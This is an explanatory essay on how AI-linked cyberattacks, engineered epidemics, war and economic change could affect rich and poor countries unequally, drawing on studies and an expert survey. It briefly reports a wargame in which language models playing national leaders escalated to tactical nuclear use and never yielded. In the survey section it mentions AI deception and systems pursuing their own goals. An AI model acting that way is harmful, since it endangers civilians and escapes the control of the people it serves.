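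Mythos users and Anthropic found about 135,000 flaws between April and October, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches, or about 7% of that number. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Even so, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough and that defenders of critical infrastructure were severely short of resources.

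Countries outside the programmes still benefit from repairs to widely used software. With help from OpenAI's models, Poland's response team found six flaws in the software of MikroTik, whose routers are popular with internet providers in many poorer countries. MikroTik released fixes that any owner can install. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI also prepared patches, at a cost of $1.2 million, for 948 potential flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

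But a patch protects only those who install it, and once it is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. A country with many old, rarely updated computers could therefore become less safe just as others become safer. No one has measured the size of this effect for AI-discovered flaws. It could grow if attackers get similar abilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months.

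### Epidemics

The evidence that AI makes an engineered epidemic more likely is weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold novices back.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn a series of harmless tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the core tasks, not a meaningful difference. But the AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks, and today's models are much stronger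 than those tested, so the trial is only modestly reassuring.

COVID-19 provides the best data on how the harm from a new disease differs among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that 2020 and 2021 had 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above those expected without the pandemic. The shares of world population below are approximate.

| Income group | Share of excess deaths | Share of world population |
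|---|---|---|
| High-income | 15% | 16% |
| Upper-middle-income | 28% | 32% |
| Lower-middle-income | 53% | 43% |
| Low-income | 4% | 9% |

The poorest countries seem to have had relatively low death rates from COVID-19. This may be partly because many of them don't register all deaths, so WHO had to fill the gaps with models. It is also partly because COVID-19 rarely killed the young, and low-income countries have young populations. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) compared people of the same age and found that an infection was roughly twice as likely to kill in developing countries as in high-income ones. Poor countries were therefore more vulnerable at any given age, but their young populations kept this from showing in overall death rates.

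Countries within each group fared very differently. Peru had one of the highest excess death rates in the world. The United States did badly for a rich country, although it had come first in a prominent ranking of epidemic preparedness. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had fewer deaths than expected over the two years. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders early and kept most people uninfected until vaccines arrived.

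Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries late. Britain began its vaccination programme on 8 December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery outside India eleven weeks later, to Ghana on 24 February 2021. The gap in supply lasted far longer. By the start of 2022, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries.

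*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) used a model to estimate how that delay affected deaths. If every low-income country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries than they did. Reaching WHO's 40% target would have prevented 111% more. Supply wasn't the only problem. Bulgaria could buy vaccines through the European Union, but fewer than a third of its people were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021, and its excess death rate was among the highest in Europe.

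An engineered outbreak could hit different countries hardest than COVID-19 did. Low-income countries have young populations, which would no longer protect them if the disease killed children and young adults as readily as the old. Suppose everyone had the same chance of catching such a disease, and the difference in care still doubled the risk of death in low-income countries. Their death rate would then be twice that of high-income countries, whereas in the WHO's COVID-19 figures it was about half.

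An attacker could also choose where an outbreak began. A capital city in a powerful country might be the most likely target, and international flights would probably carry the disease to other well-connected countries next. Those countries would have less warning than remote ones, but more laboratories, hospital beds and vaccine factories. Africa imports about 99% of its vaccines, so unless it makes more of its own, it could again have to wait while other regions supply themselves first. AI might help design vaccines faster, but a country with no supply contract would still need someone willing to sell or give it doses.

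A disease much deadlier than COVID-19 might keep nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff at home. Rich countries depend heavily on such workers, so their hospitals and supply chains could fail in a way they did not in 2020. This has no good modern precedent.

### War

Most wars are fought in poorer countries. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, 28 of them in Africa. People in these countries are likely to face new weapons early, even if their country has no AI industry.

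Useful military AI doesn't require a frontier model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Restrictions on advanced chips therefore do little to keep weapons that use such models away from a poor government or a militia.

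In an early example from Libya, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters in 2020, according to a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The drones could find and attack targets without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone while acting on its own.

Remote-controlled drones give a clearer idea of the danger to civilians. In January 2022 an Ethiopian government drone struck a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, in the Tigray region, and killed at least 57 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. A person chose that target, but autonomy could let an army carry out many more strikes with few trained operators, or it could make strikes more accurate. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how much the army cares about avoiding civilians.

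AI also influences decisions about whom to attack. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking each target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the people exposed to the system's errors had no way to discover or correct them.

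The evidence about national leaders comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. The models were older than today's, and no government is known to have handed such decisions to a language model. The result is a reason to worry about leaders who rely on a model's advice in a crisis, but it is little help in estimating how likely nuclear war is.

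### How war spreads through food

Wars kill many people who are never near the fighting. The UN Development Programme estimated that Yemen's war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, nearly 60% of them from indirect causes such as hunger, disease and unsafe water. Yemen imports about 90% of its wheat, so damage to ports and a collapsing currency could quickly make food unaffordable.

A distant war can do similar harm. Africa bought 44% of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine in 2018–2020, according to the UN trade agency UNCTAD, and Somalia bought more than 90%. World food prices reached a record in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People in rich countries paid more for bread, but many people had to eat less in countries where families already spent half their income on food.

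Nuclear war could do this on a much larger scale, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. The US-Russia war would kill about 360 million people directly. Most of the famine victims would live in countries that took no part in the fighting.

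These numbers depend on how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2018, a Los Alamos National Laboratory team led by Reisner simulated a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found no significant long-term cooling. The famine estimates also assume that food trade stops. They are best read as a warning about a plausible outcome whose size is very uncertain.

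### How the order of countries changes

The table applies this evidence to four countries. The entries are judgements, and those about AI-aided events are all inferred.

| | Cyberattack | Engineered epidemic | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frequent target; strong means of recovery | Early infections likely; early vaccines | Possible nuclear target; large food surplus in normal times |
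| India | Frequent target; some companies have had Mythos | Crowded cities; makes its own vaccines | Nuclear-armed neighbours; many poor people at risk from food prices |
| Somalia | Less attractive target; mobile money hard to replace | Weak hospitals; late vaccines | Conflict already under way; imports most of its wheat |
| New Zealand | Highly connected; capable institutions | Can close its borders | Remote from likely targets; large food surplus |

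The United States and India are likely to face the most cyberattacks, and Somalia among the fewest. But a given epidemic or food shortage would probably do the most harm in Somalia. The United States' ranking differs most between these two measures, because its wealth and power attract attackers but also help it recover. After a large nuclear war, however, its wealth might not help much, since its own harvests could fail.

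Small countries can partly make up for limited resources by pooling them. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that no single state could cope with a catastrophic AI harm that crossed borders. Tran's examples of joint action include the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries send one another emergency help. This gives a small member such as Malta a way to cope that Somalia lacks. Such arrangements work best when a disaster hits only a few members at a time, and could fail if all of them needed help at once.

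### Island refuges

New Zealand does well against two of the three hazards, and researchers have asked whether islands like it could keep a society going while others collapsed. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, scoring each on nine features of its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. Australia and New Zealand then did well in the first two years of COVID-19, which lends some support to the idea of island refuges, though closing the borders would not keep out a disease that had already arrived unnoticed.

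*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022) compares 38 island countries on 13 factors, starting with whether they could still feed themselves after a severe loss of sunlight. The most resilient were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu are lower-middle-income countries whose people grow much of their own food, so the ranking has little to do with wealth.

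A modern society needs energy and manufactured parts as well as food. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand's energy supply would be precarious without trade, and that the country could not manufacture many essential parts. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, which it needs to harvest and deliver crops. Australia has more industry but might be a target in a war because it is an ally of the United States and hosts American military facilities.

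Refuges would also do little for people elsewhere, because they could take in only a tiny fraction of those whose own countries had failed. The five most resilient islands together have about 34 million inhabitants, roughly 0.4% of the world's population. They might still improve humanity's chances of recovering from a catastrophe.

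## Would advanced AI widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Preparing for cyberattacks, epidemics and wars costs money, and AI could change how much money each country has. *What will AI do to global inequality* points out that the World Bank calls AI a lifeline that developing countries should grasp, while the UN Development Programme warns of a new era of rising inequality between countries. Both could be right, because poor countries can grow richer and still fall further behind. Most of the models discussed here predict a wider gap. Poor countries are more likely to become poorer in absolute terms if they sell goods or services that AI makes cheaper, or if AI replaces manual work as well as office work.

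### Fewer jobs at risk

The optimistic case rests on figures that accompany the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). La Nación's *La paradoja del atraso* (2026) reports that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are highly exposed to automation by generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code), compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make workers much more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries and 18.7% in the richest ones. Developing countries would therefore seem to face about a third as much disruption as rich ones and get almost nine-tenths as much benefit.

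S. Anukriti, a co-author of the World Bank report, told La Nación that developing economies have less to fear from AI and more to gain. The figures support only the claim that they have less to fear, since 16.2% is less than 18.7%. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the report, argues in *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?* that the gains could be large because many countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials, and AI could help fill these gaps.

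Researchers have several ways to estimate how exposed a job is. A common method, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) used in 2023, works roughly like this:

1. List the tasks that make up each occupation.
2. Score each task from 0 to 1 for how well current AI could do it. The ILO had a language model, GPT-4, give the scores.
3. Look at the average score for the occupation and at how much the scores vary. If nearly all are high, AI could take over most of the job. If some are high and others low, AI could do part of the job and leave the worker more time for the rest.
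4. Count how many people in each country work in each occupation.

Some invented scores show how this sorts jobs:

| Job | Scores for three tasks | Average | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.83 | Replaces much of the job |
| Nurse | 0.9 for notes, 0.5 for care plans, 0.1 for dressing wounds | 0.5 | Helps with part of the job |
| Farm labourer | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.13 | Changes little |

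Poor countries have few clerks and many farm labourers, so a small share of their jobs is at risk. The results also depend on which jobs researchers count. *The AI Pyramid* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that AI affects 60% of employment in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Those figures are much higher than the World Bank's because they include jobs that AI could help as well as jobs it could replace. The World Bank finds that most exposure measures use similar methods and give similar rankings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

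### Why low exposure isn't safety

The World Bank stresses that its automation figures are not forecasts of layoffs. A low exposure score also doesn't mean that a job is safe. Exposure measures are based on the tasks people do in a country, and generally leave out competition from machines abroad. A seamstress in Bangladesh, for example, has a low score because a chatbot can't sew, but she could still lose her job if an automated factory in Germany took her employer's orders.

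The exposure scores also describe current AI. The World Bank's analysis finds that how large the effects are will depend partly on whether AI learns to do manual tasks. If cheap robots could sew and pick fruit, farm labourers' scores would rise and the poorest countries could become the most exposed.

Low exposure to AI puts poor countries at a disadvantage even without robots. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3% in high-income countries, according to *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*. The article argues that AI raises productivity by disrupting work, so a country that avoids the disruption also misses the productivity gains. This is slightly overstated, because a country can benefit from cheaper foreign software or medicines without changing its own jobs much, though its share of the gains would be small.

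AI could even disrupt jobs in some countries without bringing them an economic boom. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026) quotes an ILO finding that workers in low-income countries whose jobs AI could automate generally have good enough internet access for this to happen, while many of the workers AI could help lack the access they need to benefit.

So far, the evidence on jobs is fairly encouraging for developing countries. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more workers in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But that growth might have happened without AI, and it is weak evidence of how much more capable systems would affect jobs.

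### Who is there to use it?

AI is most useful alongside complements such as electricity, internet connections, digital records and people who know what to ask for. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, argues in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that low- and middle-income countries don't have enough of these. Managers, technicians and professionals make up less than 10% of their workers, compared with 41% in high-income countries.

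Companies currently add AI to the work of people they already employ. An accountant might first use it to write emails and later to prepare whole tax returns. A country with few accountants has fewer jobs where AI can be introduced this way. AI is also less effective in markets and clinics that keep no structured records. In *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues likewise expect poorer countries to benefit less, because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI brings most of its gains.

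Access to AI is spreading quickly by historical standards. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries made up half of its traffic, though they have about three-quarters of the world's people. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 5% in middle-income countries and less than 1% in low-income ones, according to Chiang Rai Times' *AI Named Key Opportunity for Developing Nations* (2026).

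The benefits also seem to reach very few people within poor countries. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses data on how people use AI to value the time it saves at $2.7 trillion a year. On the paper's index, which is close to 1 when a small group produces nearly all the value, developing economies score almost 1.0 and high-income economies average 0.4 to 0.5. The value of saved time may overstate the extra output, since workers might spend the time on something less useful. Still, it's hard to see how a whole economy could catch up if only a small group of professionals gained from AI.

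Experiments with individual workers are more encouraging. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% among the least skilled and experienced. If AI generally helps beginners most, countries short of experts might gain the most from it. But these beginners were employees who already had computers and an assistant that had learned from their company's best staff, and a village shopkeeper has neither yet.

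Björkegren thinks fully automated knowledge work might suit poor countries better than tools that assist professionals. A shopkeeper with little schooling could ask an AI system for a complete marketing plan. Kenya has only two doctors for every 10,000 people, so a system that could diagnose patients alone would be more useful there than one that saved doctors time. This runs against the usual advice in rich countries, which is to design AI that assists workers rather than replacing them. But someone would still have to notice when a fully automated system was wrong, and poor countries have few experts who could.

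### The loss of service-led growth

Many countries became rich by moving workers from farms into factories that exported clothes, toys and electronics. India and the Philippines also grew by selling services such as call centres, software and bookkeeping to foreign companies, which economists call service-led growth. AI threatens this route because an American bank that can automate its customer support has less reason to pay people in Manila to do it. Bengio and colleagues warn that such automation could close off a traditional path to development.

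Industry associations estimated in 2024 and 2025 that such work employed about 1.8 million people in the Philippines and 5.8 million in India. Those in India are only around 1% of the country's workers, but they earn far more than average and bring in foreign currency. The World Bank finds that generative AI is already reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially in companies with foreign customers.

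Karthik Tadepalli, a former development economist, thinks this kind of service industry is dead. He argues in *Six takes on AI and global development* (Tadepalli, 2026) that it was an overrated path to growth anyway, because other countries might never have been able to copy India. If he is right, the direct loss would be large for a few countries and small for most. He is also sceptical of growth based on local services such as shops and transport, which are safer from AI but can't grow very far without manufacturing because they need goods to sell and carry.

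The Korea Times (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It credits India's success partly to its many English speakers, and argues that AI translation lets other countries use similar methods without a large English-speaking population. However, its example is digital tools for farmers, not outsourced work such as answering calls for an American bank. Translation helps a Senegalese worker reach English-speaking customers, but the same AI may be able to serve those customers without her.

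### Profits and taxes earned abroad

When a company in a poor country replaces a worker with AI, some of the money that used to stay in the country goes abroad. Suppose a company in Nairobi pays a clerk $300 a month and replaces him with a foreign AI service that costs $100 a month. The company gains $200, the clerk loses $300 and the foreign supplier receives $100. Kenya as a whole is better off only if the clerk finds other work worth more than $100 a month.

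If the supplier has few competitors and charges $250, the clerk's new work has to be worth more than $250 for the buyer's country to gain. The less competition there is among AI companies, the more likely automation is to make that country poorer, even though the company buying the AI still saves money.

If a company in Kenya replaces a clerk with AI, the government may lose the tax on his wages. It can tax the company's higher profit, but it has less power to tax an AI supplier with no office in the country. *Position* points out that chips and leading AI companies are mostly in a handful of rich countries, which can decide how to tax them. Most other countries rent computing power and have far less say over how AI is taxed, unless they find a way to tax its use.

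### What AI does to trade

The standard model of trade with capital and labour is named after the Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin. It assumes that two countries have the same know-how but that the rich one has more capital, such as machines and buildings, for each worker. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Labour is relatively cheap in the poor country, and capital is relatively cheap in the rich one.
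2. The poor country can therefore make goods that need a lot of labour, such as shirts, at low cost. The rich country has an advantage in goods that need a lot of capital, such as machinery.
3. They trade shirts for machinery. Foreign demand for shirts raises wages in the poor country, and both countries gain overall.
4. Now suppose AI-controlled robots learn to sew. This is like adding millions of workers to the world economy, except that the robots' owners collect the wages.
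5. Shirts become cheaper compared with machinery, so the poor country has to export more of them to buy the same imports. Economists call this a fall in its terms of trade.

Whether AI makes a country better or worse off through trade depends on whether it lowers the prices of the country's exports or its imports more. For example, a country that sells 60 shirts at $10 each can buy six machines at $100 each. If robots lower the price of a shirt to $7, the country can buy only 4.2 machines. But if AI also lowers the price of a machine to $50, it can buy 8.4 and is better off than before.

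Near-term generative AI mainly makes office work cheaper. Most poor countries buy more office work from abroad than they sell, so they should benefit from lower prices, though India and the Philippines are likely exceptions. Robots that can do factory work would instead hurt countries that depend on clothing exports. INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* warns that labour-saving AI could undo the gains that developing countries made from globalisation.

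The simple model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another and that both countries have the same technology. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, drop the second assumption by letting countries adopt AI at different speeds. They estimate that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to income growth in the members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20. Slow adopters get cheaper imports but lose customers to faster competitors. They can also learn from those competitors, which narrows the gap between them.

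Over ten years, income would grow about 9% more in a country at one end of that range than in a country at the other. That gap is noticeable but small compared with the existing income gap between, say, Germany and India. The estimates leave out nearly all the poorest countries.

### How much wider could the gap become?

A 2025 IMF model that includes poor countries accounts for how much of each country's economy AI could affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Bengio and colleagues cite the model's estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. In this model, better preparation and access would help poor countries, but probably not enough to close the gap.

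Even the optimistic World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries than in rich ones if developing countries' exposure to AI and rate of adoption don't change. It disagrees with the pessimists mainly about whether governments can change this.

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) is gloomier. The income gap between advanced and developing countries widens by at least 40% in about half of the paper's scenarios, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

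Their model divides work into three kinds, based on how AI affects it. AI makes the first kind more valuable, such as managing people or solving unfamiliar problems. It can replace the second kind, such as routine programming and translation. It barely affects the third, which includes most manual work. Developing countries have many manual workers and relatively few people whose work AI makes more valuable.

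The model also allows for a shortage of AI services. If an hour of computing earns $10 for an American company and $2 for a Malawian one, the American company can outbid the Malawian company whenever the price is above $2. Poor countries could then have legal access to AI but be unable to afford it. This seems most likely for the newest AI models, which need scarce chips. Infobae reports that the price of AI as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, fell about a thousandfold in three years, so shortages of older AI models are less of a worry.

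The share of one half depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to include, so it doesn't mean a 50% chance. Adding more optimistic scenarios would lower the share. The gap could also widen by 40% while poor countries grow, for example if incomes rose by 10% there and by 54% in rich countries.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that the model assumes AI will make legal services in Africa dramatically cheaper but won't improve farming at all, according to *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou*, a column in the Czech business newspaper e15. The column adds that AI already helps with rain forecasts, irrigation and plant breeding, and that demand for cheap legal help is unlikely to fall quickly because few Africans can afford a lawyer today.

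Leaving out farming is a serious omission because more than half of workers in low-income countries are farmers, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Farming produces roughly a quarter of output in those countries, so a 20% rise in farm productivity would directly add about 5% to national income. Farm productivity would have to rise by about 160% for this direct effect alone to cancel a 40% wider gap, and by more if AI also helped farmers in rich countries. The indirect effect could be larger than the direct one if better harvests let people leave farming for more productive work.

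Björkegren's essay partly answers Cowen, though he didn't write it as a reply. He doubts that even millions of data scientists could do much for small farms, because other things hold farming back. With a perfect rain forecast, a farmer would know when to sow, but she might still have no credit for fertiliser and no road to market. Yet Björkegren also recommends investing in AI weather forecasts for farmers, so he evidently expects some benefit. The two economists seem to disagree about how large that benefit would be, and trials on farms could help settle the question.

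The e15 column also argues that economists confuse inequality with poverty. It says almost everyone in the developing world will probably be better off with AI, however far ahead the rich get. Something similar happened between 1870 and 1990, when income per person grew by about 775% in the United States and by only 60% in countries such as Chad and Ethiopia, according to a World Bank study that Infobae cites. Ethiopians became richer even as the gap between them and Americans grew more than fivefold. But "almost everyone" is too confident, because a country can become poorer if its main export becomes cheap.

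### Can transfers close it?

In the model described in the same column, subsidising computing power for poor countries is an extremely inefficient way to stop the gap from widening, presumably because these countries lack the skilled people to use it. The gap in the model still grows even if rich countries give away 5% of their output every year. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid.

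Rough arithmetic suggests that advanced AI could widen the income gap between rich and poor countries even if rich countries shared some of their income. Average income is about $50,000 in high-income countries and $6,000 in the rest of the world, roughly an eightfold gap. If AI raised incomes by 54% in high-income countries and 10% elsewhere, the gap would be nearly twelvefold. The rest of the world has nearly five times as many people, so if high-income countries then gave away 5% of their income, each person elsewhere would receive about $770. The gap would fall to about tenfold, still wider than at the start.

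For someone who lives on $1,100 a year, though, $770 would be a 70% increase. Transfers could greatly reduce poverty even if they didn't stop inequality from growing.

In the model, only faster spread of knowledge, management methods and technology from abroad works well. This result fits the argument about complements, but the measure is also the hardest to arrange. Governments have tried for decades to spread good management, with mixed results.

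### If AI replaces most labour

The figures so far mostly concern AI that does some office tasks. Advanced AI could do most of them and, with good enough robots, most manual work too. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models this by treating AI as a new type of capital, "robots", that can stand in for workers. The model has a rich and a poor country, and the only basic difference between them is that the rich one is more productive to begin with.

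That difference is enough to widen the gap between the two countries. Wages are higher in the rich country, so companies there save more money by replacing workers and install more robots. The robots also work alongside the rich country's larger stock of ordinary machines and buildings. As robots improve, investment earns more in the rich country, so people in the poor country send their savings there. Output in the poor country then falls for a time.

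This is an absolute loss for the country's economy, but not for everyone in it. Savers who invest abroad earn more than they did at home, while workers at home have fewer machines to work with. In a second version, robots replace only unskilled workers. Because the poor country has more unskilled workers, the price of its exports can fall permanently, lowering its output.

Rafael Proenca accepts much of this in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026). He expects exporting to become harder and capital to flow towards rich countries, and thinks growth through labour-intensive exports will probably stop working. He wants companies in poor countries to own more robots because he expects whoever owns them to get rich. Tadepalli sees a hopeful side to this. A self-driving tractor comes with the skill to drive it, so a country could buy know-how that once took decades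 of training to build up, provided it can first find the money for the tractor.

Poor countries could fall far behind even if they eventually got every machine that rich countries have. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published an argument about Mali based on the assumptions that AI speeds up growth in the leading economies and that poor countries get the same kind of boost later. If both assumptions hold, the gap grows in the meantime.

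Forecasts differ on how fast the leading countries would grow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% is more reasonable, even though they expect AI to keep improving very quickly. The table below starts from a 50-fold gap in average income and assumes that the poor country grows at 2% a year until AI arrives there, then matches the rich country's growth rate.

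| Growth in the rich country | Gap after a 5-year delay | Gap after a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 58-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% a year | 73-fold | 226-fold |

A 20-year delay, as long as the internet took, widens the gap far more than a five-year delay. The gap then closes only if the poor country later grows faster than the rich one. In this calculation, the poor country's own income still rises by 49% over those 20 years. It would become poorer than it was only if falling export prices or departing investment pushed its growth below zero.

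### Less money for protection

A country that loses income has less to spend on hospitals, backups and emergency food. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) notes that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments little room to fund expensive plans. Many people in these countries also have no social insurance.

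A wider gap can leave a poor country less protected even if its income rises, because rich buyers help set the world price of many things that protect people. For example, a country of 10 million people with an average income of $1,000 that spent 1% of its income on computer security would have $100 million, enough to hire 2,000 engineers at $50,000 each. If its income rose by 10% while engineers' salaries rose by 54%, along with incomes in rich countries, it would have $110 million but could hire only about 1,430 engineers. The same could happen with vaccines if rich countries bid for a limited supply during an epidemic.

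AI might also make protection much cheaper, for instance by doing most of the engineers' work. A country would then need fewer engineers, and its protection would depend on whether it could get a good enough model. Nurses, well-diggers and grain stores already cost less in poor countries, so ordinary economic growth would still help pay for them.

In the formula used earlier, less protection means higher vulnerability, and the people of the poor country would be the most affected. But their lack of protection could also make a catastrophe more likely elsewhere. A government that can't afford to test for new diseases might discover an engineered outbreak weeks late, after travellers had carried it to countries that could have helped contain it.

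## Which groups are most vulnerable, and who is held responsible?

National averages can hide large differences between groups. A country may grow richer from AI while its young workers struggle to find jobs or its police use AI to watch a minority. In the broadest comparison of groups so far, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. The experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible. These are opinions, and researchers have measured harm to only a few groups, mostly from systems that fall short of advanced AI.

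### How the survey worked

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. After the first round, experts saw how the others had answered, read their comments and could change their own ratings. This method clears up misunderstandings and keeps well-known experts from swaying the others, but it can't make up for information that nobody has.

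The 24 risks range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. They considered seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, organisations that deploy AI, infrastructure providers (which supply computing power or data), governance bodies such as regulators, users, and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI affects indirectly). They also rated 14 sectors of the economy.

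The results depend heavily on three definitions, which also appear in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study:

- Vulnerability combines exposure, which is how much an actor interacts with or depends on AI, with sensitivity, which is how badly the actor would be harmed if something went wrong.
- Responsibility combines obligation (who should act), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm).
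- A catastrophe is harm at the top of a five-level scale, such as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

Vulnerability in this study therefore includes exposure, which earlier sections kept separate. Exposure also has a narrower meaning here. Taken literally, the definition implies that a farmer who has never used AI has low exposure to an epidemic that someone engineered with its help, even though the disease could easily reach her.

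### How likely did the experts think a catastrophe was?

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030, under two scenarios. Companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks in "business as usual", and make cost-effective efforts to reduce them in "pragmatic mitigations". Comparing the scenarios shows how risk differs between possible futures, while the ratings of users, developers and others concern differences between groups.

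Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
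| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or cyber-offence, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. It overlaps with the "weapons and cyberattacks" category, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fit either one.

Mitigations lowered the probability for every risk but didn't bring any below 5%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

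The figures for power centralisation come from about 80 experts who said they knew about it. They expected mitigations to cut its probability by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for competition. One of them thought power centralisation would be especially hard to reverse because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. All 272 experts could choose up to three top concerns, and 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

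The survey's definition of power centralisation also includes the "unfair distribution of benefits". An expert could therefore give this risk a high rating because AI companies might become extremely rich, without expecting anyone to take over a government.

### How seriously should we take a 10% chance?

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest applicable severity level if a risk could cause several types of harm. A $100 billion loss would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

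One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would meet the $100 billion financial threshold. This could happen even if AI made most people better off. The loss from a million deaths would be $10 trillion, a hundred times that threshold, if each victim lost 40 years of life and a year were worth $250,000, as Jones estimates for the United States.

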